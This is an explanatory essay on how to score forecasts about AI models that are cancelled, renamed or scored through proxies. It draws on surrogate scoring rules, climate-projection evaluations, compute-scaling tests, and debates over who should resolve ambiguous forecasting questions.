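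The argument also depends on Opus 4 being at least as popular with voters as Claude 3.5 Opus would have been. That is likely, since Opus 4 was a newer model of the same size class, but votes in a chat arena depend on style as well as ability. In Scale AI's similar ranking, Opus 4 tied with the smaller Sonnet 4, so its larger size had not made it more popular with those users.

Suppose a scorer guesses that Claude 3.5 Opus would have rated 40 points below Opus 4, with a standard deviation of 40 points. To beat GPT-5, it would have needed to score more than 11 points above Opus 4, which has about a 10% chance. If the scorer instead expects it to rate only 10 points below Opus 4, with the same standard deviation, the chance is about 30%. NO is more likely in both cases, but not certain.

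Under simple substitution, the answer could have depended on which successor the scorer chose. On September 30, 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked second on the site with a score of 1449, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Good Judgment Open (2025), so GPT-5 ranked no higher than Opus 4.1. A scorer who replaced Claude 3.5 Opus with Opus 4.1 could plausibly have marked the question YES, but would have marked it NO using Opus 4.

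The trader's argument does not have this problem. A stronger model's success doesn't show whether a weaker one would have succeeded, so Opus 4.1's result doesn't count for or against Claude 3.5 Opus. Opus 4's failure still counts if its 11-point deficit was real. This is a considerable advantage over substitution, which lets someone try successors until one gives the desired result.

The creator still had a good reason to prefer N/A. They ruled out successors in a comment on July 31, 2025, before GPT-5 came out, without knowing which side the rule would help. Changing it after seeing the ratings would have been unfair to anyone who had relied on it. But someone keeping a private record of who understood the two companies' prospects could reasonably count the market as a probable NO.

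### What substitution does to an 80% forecast

Many scorers will want an answer even when the proxy's result doesn't settle how Model N would have done, and will give Model N the proxy's result anyway. This changes the event the forecaster should estimate. Its probability is the 48% chance that Model N comes out and passes, plus the 40% chance that it doesn't come out multiplied by the chance that the proxy passes in that case.

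With a proxy that has a 30% chance of passing, the honest forecast is 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 60%. With one that has a 95% chance, such as a successor from the following year, it is 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 86%. An ideal proxy, as good as the withheld Model N, would pass 20% of the time, which gives 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 56%.

| Proxy's chance of passing | Honest forecast | Expected Brier score of the honest forecast | Expected Brier score of 80% |
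|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (exactly as good as the withheld model) | 56% | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.280 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.120 | 0.124 |

A forecaster who sticks to 80% expects a score of 0.28 under one proxy and 0.12 under another, although nothing about Model N has changed. If the forecaster thinks the scorer is equally likely to use either proxy, the best answer is 73%. A reader who sees that number can't tell how good the forecaster thought Model N was.

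Even the ideal proxy, a perfect copy of the missing model, moves the forecast away from 80%, because it brings back the cancellations that the words "if released" had excluded.

This problem gets worse the longer the scorer waits, because models improve and a successor that passes the benchmark will usually appear. A forecast that Model N would pass this year can then be scored as correct because a model from next year passed, so someone who always predicts early success will score well.

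It is more defensible to use a proxy only when its result settles the question, and to void the forecast otherwise, but this can still distort the score. Suppose the scorer uses only a weaker model, which passes in 10% of the cases where Model N isn't released. A cancellation can then resolve the forecast Yes but never No, so the best answer becomes 0.52/0.64, or about 81%. If the scorer uses only a stronger model, which fails in half of those cases, the best answer is 0.48/0.80, or 60%.

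Testing both a weaker and a stronger model gives 0.52/0.84, or about 62%. This is well below 80% because most withheld models in the example would have failed, so settling more of the cancellations adds more failures than successes. If the scorer could settle every cancellation, the answer would be 56% again.

A question writer who wants to allow a substitute model should say so at the start: "If the developer has not released Model N by December 31, this question resolves Yes if the model's predecessor has passed, No if its successor fails within six months, and is annulled otherwise." Forecasters will then know that the question is about the model's ability as well as the product.

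### Correcting for an imperfect proxy

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which the true outcome is missing but something related to it is available. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed that a scorer who knows how often the substitute is wrong can correct for its errors. On average, the corrected score equals the score the forecaster would have received from the true outcome.

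The method needs two error rates. Let e₁ be the chance that the proxy fails when Model N would have passed, and e₀ the chance that the proxy passes when Model N would have failed. Let B₁ be the forecast's Brier score if Model N passes, and B₀ its score if Model N fails. The corrected scores are then:

- If the proxy passes: [(1 − e₀)B₁ − e₁B₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
- If the proxy fails: [(1 − e₁)B₀ − e₀B₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

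Suppose the proxy is a successor that passes 95% of the time when Model N would have passed, and 45% of the time when Model N would have failed. Then e₁ is 0.05, e₀ is 0.45 and the divisor is 0.5. For a forecast of 80%, B₁ is 0.04 and B₀ is 0.64. If the successor passes, the corrected score is (0.55 × 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.64)/0.5, which is −0.02. If it fails, the corrected score is (0.95 × 0.64 − 0.45 × 0.04)/0.5, which is 1.18.

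| | Successor passes | Successor fails | Average if Model N would have passed | Average if Model N would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Corrected | −0.02 | 1.18 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Without the correction, a forecaster who was wrong about Model N would receive an average penalty of only 0.37, because the successor so often passes anyway. The correction restores the average penalty to 0.64. It also restores the incentive to answer honestly about whether Model N would pass, because no other answer can improve the average.

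A corrected score can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of an ordinary Brier score, and a score like 1.18 is not a fair measure of a single forecast. The correction works only over many forecasts, and a worse proxy requires more of them. If the successor would pass 85% of the time even when Model N would have failed, the same 80% forecast scores −0.26 when the successor passes and 5.74 when it fails. When e₀ and e₁ add up to 1, the proxy's result is independent of Model N's, the divisor is zero, and no correction is possible.

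The earlier argument about weaker and stronger models covers the special case in which one error rate is zero. If the substitute is always stronger than Model N, it never fails where Model N would have passed, so e₁ is 0. If it is always weaker, it never passes where Model N would have failed, so e₀ is 0.

The error rates are hard to estimate for unreleased AI models. Estimating e₀ to within ten percentage points would take about 95 earlier cases in which the older model failed and someone also tested its successor. Few product lines have that many comparable cases. A scorer could use many benchmarks for the same pair of models, but the results would be correlated. The earlier cases would also all involve released models, and withheld models may be different.

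A wrong guess about e₀ can undo the correction. If the scorer assumes that e₀ is 45% when it is really 85%, a forecaster who was wrong about Model N gets an average of 0.16 instead of 0.64. That is worse than leaving the score uncorrected when e₀ really is 45%.

Liu and Chen also offered a way to estimate the error rates without knowing any true outcomes. The scorer treats one forecaster's report as a noisy version of the truth, and looks at how often one, two or three forecasters answer yes to the same question. From these frequencies, the scorer can work out how often the reports are wrong, if they also know whether more than half of the events happened. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a version of this method for forecasts about whether research articles can be reproduced, which would have been slow to check.

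The method assumes that forecasters' mistakes are independent given the true answer, and that error rates stay the same across many questions. People forecasting an unreleased model have mostly read the same leaks and listened to the same company. If the leaks are too optimistic, the forecasters will be wrong in the same direction, and the method will count their agreement as accuracy.

Proxy scoring rules are simpler than surrogate scoring rules and, despite the name, don't require a proxy model. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues scored forecasts against an estimated probability instead of an outcome of 1 or 0. The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and that estimate. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that surrogate rules correct for noise in a yes-or-no outcome, while proxy rules apply the ordinary score directly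 to a probability.

For the probability, Witkowski and colleagues used the crowd's average forecast, pushed away from 50%. If the average is y, the adjusted figure is y²/(y² + (1 − y)²), so a crowd average of 60% becomes 69%. Someone who gave Model N 80% would then get a penalty of about 0.01, and someone who gave it 40% would get about 0.09. The adjustment makes sense because each forecaster has only part of the available evidence, which tends to make the average too cautious.

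One study tested scoring forecasters against the crowd's forecast, using 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project. These scores predicted which forecasters would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on the actual outcomes did, at least when there were few questions to score.

A crowd can estimate the probability that Model N would pass if released, so the scorer can keep the forecast's original condition, which substituting another model doesn't allow. But the score is proper only if the crowd's estimate is right on average. If the true chance is 40% and the crowd's estimate is 69%, a forecaster who can predict that estimate does best by saying 69%. Forecasters who doubted a heavily advertised model are the most likely to lose, and after a cancellation nobody can prove that they were right.

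### Which model answered?

Scorers usually know when they are using a proxy, but in June 2026 several testers had trouble telling whether they were. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with filters that screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Testers who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal instead, unless they chose to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

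Testers differed in how they scored the tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its index, and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall Vals AI index was 75.14% with the substitute answers and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. But on GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

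A forecaster who gave an 80% chance that Fable 5 would reach 90% on GPQA Diamond would get a Brier score of 0.04 from the first figure and 0.64 from the second. Both figures came from the same company's tests of a released model called Fable 5. The first partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance, and the second mostly measures how often the filters stopped Fable 5 from answering.

Leaving out the flagged questions is another option, but it changes the test. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it had handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Adding the tasks that Opus 4.8 had partly or wholly answered changed the pass rates to 22.0% for Fable 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The order stayed the same, but the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 grew from one point to two. The tasks that Fable 5 handled alone also contain fewer of the science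 questions that set off the filters.

The right figure depends on what the forecast was about. If it predicted what customers would be able to do with Fable 5, the substitute model's answers should count, because customers get them too. They should not count if it predicted the underlying model's ability, but an outsider then can't measure that ability on the flagged subjects at all.

Independent testers could not use Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model as Fable 5. Fable 5 is a natural proxy for it, though it is weaker on flagged subjects. If Fable 5 passes a science test with its filters on, Mythos 5 would almost certainly pass too. Fable 5's score of 55.56% is not evidence that Mythos 5 would do badly, because most of the lost points came from questions that Fable 5 never got to answer.

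## Testing the relationship the forecaster claimed

A model's name can also stand for how much of a resource went into building it. For each whole-numbered GPT, OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute (the total calculation done to train a model) as for the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Someone who predicted in 2023 what "GPT-5" could do may therefore have been predicting the abilities of a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute. The rules of one prediction market, Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*, defined "GPT-5" in this way, as "a scaled up version of GPT-4", even if reporters knew it only by a codename.

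Such a forecast has the form "this much input gives this much ability." A scorer can test it on any model whose input is known, even if the developer cancels the named model, renames it or builds something smaller. The scorer works out what the forecaster should have expected from this proxy, given its actual input, and compares that with the proxy's result. Simple substitution instead treats the proxy's result as if it were the missing model's.

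This reading tests the forecaster's reasoning more directly than the others. If the relationship holds, readers have some reason to trust the next forecast based on it, even though the first was about a model that was never released.

### Climate projections with the wrong emissions

Climate scientists have the most experience with this kind of scoring. A projection of global temperature depends on the physics in the climate model and on assumptions about how much greenhouse gas people will emit. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, points out that a model with perfect physics would still project the wrong temperature if the modelers assumed too much carbon dioxide in the air by 2020, as some did.

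Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterward, up to 2017. They first compared the projected and observed warming over time. Then they compared warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square meter. They expressed the result as

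implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square meter, the implied warming is 1.85°C per doubling. A projection with the wrong emissions can still get this figure right.

The observations were uncertain too, so Hausfather and colleagues combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of the real forcing. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95% range for the difference between the two included zero.

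Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations when judged by warming over time, and 14 were when judged by warming per unit of forcing. Five changed from a miss to a match, and one changed from a match to a miss. That one, published by Mitchell in 1970, had projected about the right temperatures because two errors canceled out. Its climate responded too strongly to forcing, but its assumed forcing was too low because it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

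The adjustment therefore did not simply make the test more lenient. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 on both tests. *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure in the sixth assessment by the IPCC, the UN climate panel, shows the same two comparisons side by side.

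### Hansen's 1988 projection

The adjustment made the most difference to a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. They ran one climate model with three scenarios for future emissions and called the middle one, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible."

| Scenario | Assumed growth in forcing | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (high emissions) | 97% faster than the real growth | 0.38 | 0.81 |
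| B (middle) | 27% faster than the real growth | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C (drastic cuts) | Roughly none after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and critics cited it as a failure. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed by roughly 21% too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. Hausfather and colleagues judged Scenario B inconsistent with observations on the amount of warming but consistent on warming per unit of forcing.

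The adjustment works well only if the real input resembled the assumed one. Scenario C failed the adjusted test even though it came from the same climate model as Scenario B and its physics was no worse. The oceans take decades to warm, so temperatures keep rising after forcing levels off, and dividing by the small change in forcing makes the climate look too sensitive. In most of the 17 projections, forcing grew at no more than 1.3 times the real rate, but forecasters who expected 100 times GPT-4's compute were much further off.

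### From GPT-3 to PaLM

Lukas Finnveden's 2020 forecast, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, was already in a form that suits this test. It related the benchmark scores of eight models of different sizes from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to how well each model predicted the next word. It then used published scaling laws, formulas linking that skill to a model's size and training data, to project the scores of larger models. Each projected score was for an amount of input rather than a date or a product.

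In 2022, Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Finnveden's follow-up, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, placed PaLM on the old graph by its size and amount of training data, so the test didn't depend on whether PaLM counted as the next GPT. PaLM's average score was right on the trend, although it did better than expected on some types of task and worse on others.

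Finnveden cautioned that the average gave every benchmark equal weight, and that newer research had shown the scaling laws behind the graph didn't describe the most efficient way to train. Training methods had also had two years to improve, which should have put PaLM above the line, so a result on the line could count as a slight disappointment.

### How large a jump?

To apply the test to GPT-5, the scorer must first establish how much compute the forecaster assumed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, so the old pattern would put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10²⁷. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 10²⁷ for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *Scaling*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing in September 2024, Ethan Mollick expected GPT-5 to be among a new generation of models needing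 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations.

These figures all describe a big jump, but they differ by a factor of about 20, so a scorer should use the forecaster's own number. If the forecaster wrote only that GPT-5 would be "much bigger," the test can't be very precise.

The next step is to find models near that level. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which many people had expected to be called GPT-5, so GPT-5 is a poor test of what a large jump in compute would do. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for some other candidates.

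| Model | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preliminary) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (low precision) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| GPT-5, if the old pattern had continued | about 2 × 10²⁷ | 100 |

The scorer then compares predicted and observed ability. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow did this for GPT-4.5 using Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight of them within eight months, so training methods had little time to change, and their scores show roughly how much extra compute improved performance. tmychow extrapolated this trend from GPT-4, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend.

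Mollick tested the same idea with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had the highest benchmark scores yet of any base model (one without extra training in step-by-step reasoning), which he took in One Useful Thing as a sign that the scaling law still held. This is weaker evidence than tmychow's comparison, because a model can set a record and still improve less than it should have for its compute. Nobody can tell whether that happened unless the forecast specifies the expected gain.

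Wildeford reports in *GPT-5* that many experienced testers found the model an incremental improvement. But OpenAI hadn't used 100 times the compute, so the disappointing result partly reflects a wrong input to the forecast, as with Hansen's Scenario B. It doesn't show whether forecasters were right about what 100 times the compute would achieve.

### Model N with a tenth of the compute

Suppose Model N's predecessor scored 40% on the benchmark. The forecaster expects Model N to use 100 times as much compute, and expects each tenfold increase to add 20 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Two tenfold increases would take Model N to 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. That gives it about an 80% chance of passing a threshold of 70%.

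The developer cancels Model N and releases a model with only ten times its predecessor's compute. That model scores 57%, which is 23 points below the forecaster's central estimate for Model N. The forecaster's relationship predicts 60% for a model with this much compute, so the wrong assumption about compute accounts for 20 of the 23 points and the relationship accounts for only 3.

To get a Brier score, the scorer can calculate the result that the forecaster would have given the smaller model an 80% chance of reaching. With a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 6 points, that result is about 55%. The model reached it, so the claim about the relationship scores 0.04. The scorer should calculate the 55% before looking up the model's result, to avoid the temptation to choose a threshold that the model passed.

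This assumes that the scorer knows the compute exactly. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the model had between 4.5 and 22 times its predecessor's compute, and the forecaster's relationship predicts anything from 53% to 67%. The actual 57% is within that range, but it would also fit a gain of anywhere from 13 to 26 points per tenfold increase in compute, so it hardly distinguishes this forecaster from someone who expected 15 or 25 points. A scorer would need several models, or much better compute estimates, to tell them apart.

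### Estimating compute from the outside

The factor of 2.2 is realistic. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers often don't report training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

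A scorer shouldn't use such estimates to test a claim about compute and ability, because the argument would be circular. A model with high scores gets a high compute estimate, and its scores then match what one would expect from that much compute. The 6.4 × 10²⁵ figure for GPT-4.5 appears to be such an estimate.

Evidence about hardware avoids the circularity but is also vague. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak speed, training took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute, compared with 3 times in the table. If GPT-4.5 used 27 times as much, each tenfold increase in compute produced only a third as much improvement as the table implies.

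The same uncertainty affects forecasts about compute alone. In June 2025, traders on Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* put an 88% chance on more than 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ and GPT-5 used less, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.77. If GPT-4.5 used several times more, GPT-5 could have used less than GPT-4.5 and still exceeded 1.5 × 10²⁶. If OpenAI doesn't report a figure, the market relies on the first credible estimate in Epoch AI's database.

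Even with a developer's own figure, the scorer would have to decide what compute to count. Epoch AI's comparison covers only each model's final training run. Epoch AI thinks that, with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear whether to count the compute used for a larger model that produces training data for a smaller one, as Behemoth did for Maverick.

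Behemoth is one of the better test cases, although Meta never released it. Meta disclosed its size and the amount of training data, so Epoch AI could calculate its compute directly, and Meta published some of its scores. A forecast of what a model could do with 2.5 times GPT-4's compute can therefore be checked against Behemoth, though the doubts about Meta's own testing still apply.

### When compute buys more than it used to

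Developers keep finding better ways to train AI models, so the relationship between compute and ability is less stable than the physics of the atmosphere, which was the same in 2017 as in 1988.

According to Epoch AI, developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later phase that shapes how a model answers and solves problems. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. This helps explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding with less training compute.

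When a model passes a test with less compute than the forecaster expected, the effect on the forecast depends on whether the forecaster thought the extra compute was sufficient or necessary. Suppose a forecaster expected a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute to pass, and a model with 10 times passes. The result supports a claim that 100 times would be enough, since the same methods with more compute should do at least as well, but it disproves a claim that passing would take 100 times. "GPT-5 will pass because it will be 100 times bigger" could mean either.

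A scorer can limit the problem by using only models trained much like the ones the forecaster knew. For a forecast from 2023, GPT-4.5 is a better choice than GPT-5. But such models become rarer as developers adopt new methods, and the result becomes less relevant to current AI.

Alternatively, the scorer can convert better methods into an equivalent amount of compute, so a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten counts as ten times more compute. But researchers measure that factor from model performance, so the scorer could explain away almost any miss by adjusting it. The scorer should base the conversion on other models and benchmarks, and set it before checking the forecast.

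AI developers decide how much compute to use partly by looking at how much it improves their models, whereas nobody changes their emissions because a climate model turns out to be too sensitive. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI focused on post-training because the returns were better. Josh You, an analyst there, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. If so, the absence of a much larger GPT-5 is some evidence against a forecaster who thought making models larger was the best way to improve them. Developers may also withhold large models that disappoint them, as Meta reportedly did with Behemoth, so a test that uses only released models will tend to make compute look more valuable than it is.

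### One score for the input, one for the relationship

A forecaster can be right about how compute affects a model's performance and wrong about how much compute a developer will use. Climate modelers have a good excuse for the second kind of error, since their expertise is in physics, and Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody can expect them to predict economic growth and human behavior. An AI forecaster who wrote that GPT-5 would use 100 times GPT-4's compute has less of an excuse, because what AI companies will build is usually part of the subject. Scoring only the claimed relationship between compute and performance would be too lenient on that forecaster.

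Reporting two scores is better. Suppose the forecaster in the example had also given a 70% chance that the developer would train a model with at least 50 times the predecessor's compute by December 31, but the largest model the developer trained by then used only 10 times as much.

| Claim | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 70% chance of at least 50 times the compute | 10 times | 0.49 |
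| Relationship | 80% chance of at least 55% with 10 times the compute | 57% | 0.04 |

The average is about 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, and it describes neither forecast well. The 0.04 is the relevant score for a company deciding whether a larger training run is worth the money. A school deciding when to change its exams because of AI should pay more attention to the 0.49, since a correct relationship helps little if the forecaster expects the compute years too early.

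The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions about compute and ability separately, comparing each with the scenario's dates. This doesn't quite test the relationship between them, which would mean working out what ability the scenario implied for the compute that companies actually had. That would be difficult, because the AI Futures Project was very unsure how large the biggest training runs of 2025 had been.

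Question writers can also ask directly about the input, in this case compute. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) resolved Yes in August 2025, but that result didn't show whether the model was trained with much more compute than earlier ones. In a related Metaculus question, forecasters predict when developers will release models trained with given multiples of GPT-4's compute, whatever the models are called.

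To make the relationship testable, forecasters could publish several scenarios, as Hansen did. The forecast about Model N might read: "There is a 70% chance of at least 50 times the compute by December 31. I expect a score of 60% with 10 times the compute and 80% with 100 times, with standard deviations of 6 and 12 points." If the developer then builds a model somewhere in that range, a scorer can test the relationship without guessing what the forecaster meant. If nobody does, the relationship stays untested and the scorer can score only the 70%.

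## Who chooses the reading, and when

When a developer cancels a model, two forecasters who disagreed about it can both claim to have been right. Suppose an enthusiast gave an 80% chance that Model N would pass the threshold by December 31, and a skeptic gave 20%. The developer cancels Model N, and a rival company's model passes. The enthusiast argues that the forecast was about the best AI available, the skeptic points out that Model N never passed, and each claims a Brier score of 0.04.

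Both readings are reasonable, but each forecaster picked one after seeing the result. People who score forecasts disagree most sharply about whether to allow this. Some argue that after the deadline a scorer may look up facts but should not decide what the question meant. Others reply that no question can cover every way a product launch can go wrong, so someone will eventually have to interpret it.

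### Rules and principles

Accountants have a similar disagreement. American accounting standards rely heavily on detailed rules, while international standards lean more on general principles, such as consistency and a fair picture of a company's finances. Rules are predictable, but companies find gaps in them, and every new financial product creates another. Principles cover cases nobody foresaw, but they require trust in whoever applies them.

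Forecasting sites have mostly chosen rules. The argument for stating principles as well starts with readers, who care about the event rather than the wording of the question. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details, so the market resolved No.

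A published principle, such as "if a source fails, use the best evidence about the event itself," would have produced a Yes. For AI, the principle might be "score forecasts about ability by what models can do," so that a question about Model N would not depend on the name a model is marketed under. Forecasters would know in advance how the scorer will fill gaps in the rules, even before anyone has found those gaps.

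The main objection is that the harm from uncertainty about the resolution outweighs the benefit of an occasional better verdict. Forecasters have to predict the judge's ruling as well as the event. In an earlier example, a one-in-four chance of an unexpected ruling moved the best answer for Model N from 80% to about 69%. Traders who see a site change its criteria halfway through a market may stop using the site. Principles also work best among a few people who think alike, and a large forecasting site has thousands of users with differing views.

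A sensible compromise is to use the author's intent to settle unclear wording, but never to override clear wording. The North Korean market would still resolve No under that rule, because its requirement was clear. If a forecast refers to "GPT-5" and two models fit, the author's intent would determine which one counts.

It doesn't settle the case of Model N, because people disagree about whether the wording is clear. On Russell's view, "Model N will pass" is plainly false if there is no Model N, while on Strawson's, the sentence doesn't cover that case. Whoever decides that the wording is unclear has largely chosen the reading.

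The objection is therefore strongest when nobody announced in advance who would interpret the question and how. If the question's author names a judge and states the principles before anyone forecasts, forecasters can ask the judge about likely problems and allow for any remaining doubt. The judge still rules after the outcome, but under a procedure everyone accepted beforehand.

### Five possible judges

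The forecaster knows best what the forecast meant, but also has the most to gain from misremembering it. Tetlock's experts readily made excuses when their forecasts failed, and even after the careful self-grading of *AI 2027*, readers argued over whether Agent-1 had arrived. The forecaster is therefore better suited to giving evidence about the forecast's meaning than to deciding it. Notes and comments from before the deadline are good evidence of what the forecaster meant, while an explanation that first appears after the result is weak evidence.

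The question's author knows why the question was worth asking and usually has no stake in any one forecast, but some authors also trade. Gil warns that a corrupt judge can bet in a market and then resolve it for profit, and that vague wording makes this easier, though he expected competition between sites to keep it rare. The creator of the Manifold market on Claude 3.5 Opus and GPT-5 handled the choice of reading well by ruling out successors before GPT-5 came out.

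A platform's administrators are further from the dispute and see enough questions to treat similar ones alike. Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus. They may clarify an open question, preferably early and without changing its meaning much, because a late change can hurt people who have already answered. If nobody complained about unclear wording while the question was open, Metaculus demands stronger evidence from anyone who complains afterward. This gives forecasters a reason to report a problem early instead of saving it as an excuse.

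When a question's data source stops working, Metaculus administrators try to find an equivalent source, unless the question forbids it. This policy covers only the source of a result, so it doesn't let them replace Model N with another model.

For questions that could be among its most important 1%, Metaculus can use a Resolution Council, one or more people named in the question as its judges. Forecasters then know who will decide and can study how those people think. Gil points out that having a judge is only a small problem for forecasters if they can predict the ruling.

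In 2016, two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. They had not settled what "regularly" meant, or whether a company's test kitchen that gave the food away counted as a restaurant selling it. An arbiter eventually ruled but, according to Gil, was still not certain that the ruling was right.

When an old forecast named no judge, an independent panel is the best choice. The organizers of one forecasting contest promised to consult at least three outsiders on disputed questions, without telling them the organizers' hypotheses or the participants' identities. A panel judging AI forecasts could go further by deciding what would count as success before someone else looks up what happened. It would see the forecast's wording and date and the forecaster's reasons, with the names of the forecaster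 and the model removed. Experts will often guess the model, so at least one panelist should come from outside the field.

### Four graders of one essay

The best way to find out how much the judge matters is to give several judges the same text. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of predictions about AI. Its best-known prediction is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plausible by 2027. He defined AGI as AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

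A reading group graded the essay in AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025). In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had the AI model Claude check the main claims. Within months, Dubach (2026) also graded the essay in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, as did Edison (2026) in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*.

| Claim | AGI Friday, autumn 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Dubach, May to August 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
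|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge spending on AI infrastructure | On schedule | Ahead of prediction | Mostly confirmed | Exceeded |
| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025/26 | Ambiguous | Benchmarks broadly as expected | Not graded | On track |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Plausible | Behind, at $60 billion at most | Not graded | Behind |
| Open-source models fade | Not graded | Missed | Right that know-how would spread, wrong about how | Wrong |
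| US government takes over the AGI effort by 2027/28 | Not graded | Behind, but not yet due | "Falsified," later provisional | Open |
| AGI by 2027 | Undecided | Unresolved | Open | Open |

The graders agree most on spending, where they could compare a prediction with published figures. No row has one grader calling a claim right and another calling it wrong. They differ mostly over whether there is enough evidence for a verdict and over what Aschenbrenner claimed.

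For example, the two graders scored different versions of the claim about graduates. AGI Friday quoted the original wording, that AI would "outpace many college graduates," and found it true of homework and exams but uncertain beyond them. Edison dropped "many," added "across knowledge work," and used benchmarks of professional tasks to mark the claim as on track.

Dubach changed his verdict without any new evidence. In May he counted eight political predictions as falsified, including a voluntary merger of the leading labs, although Aschenbrenner's window for the government project ran to 2027 or 2028. The revised essay, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), still used evidence up to May 21, but it described most of these predictions as unfulfilled or reversed and called the verdict provisional because some deadlines had not passed. A rule against marking a prediction false before its deadline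 would have prevented the largest disagreement in the table.

Harris also softened the wording of a rating after a reader objected that revenue of $60 billion was within a factor of two of the prediction and that it was not yet April. Harris agreed that the rating seemed harsh.

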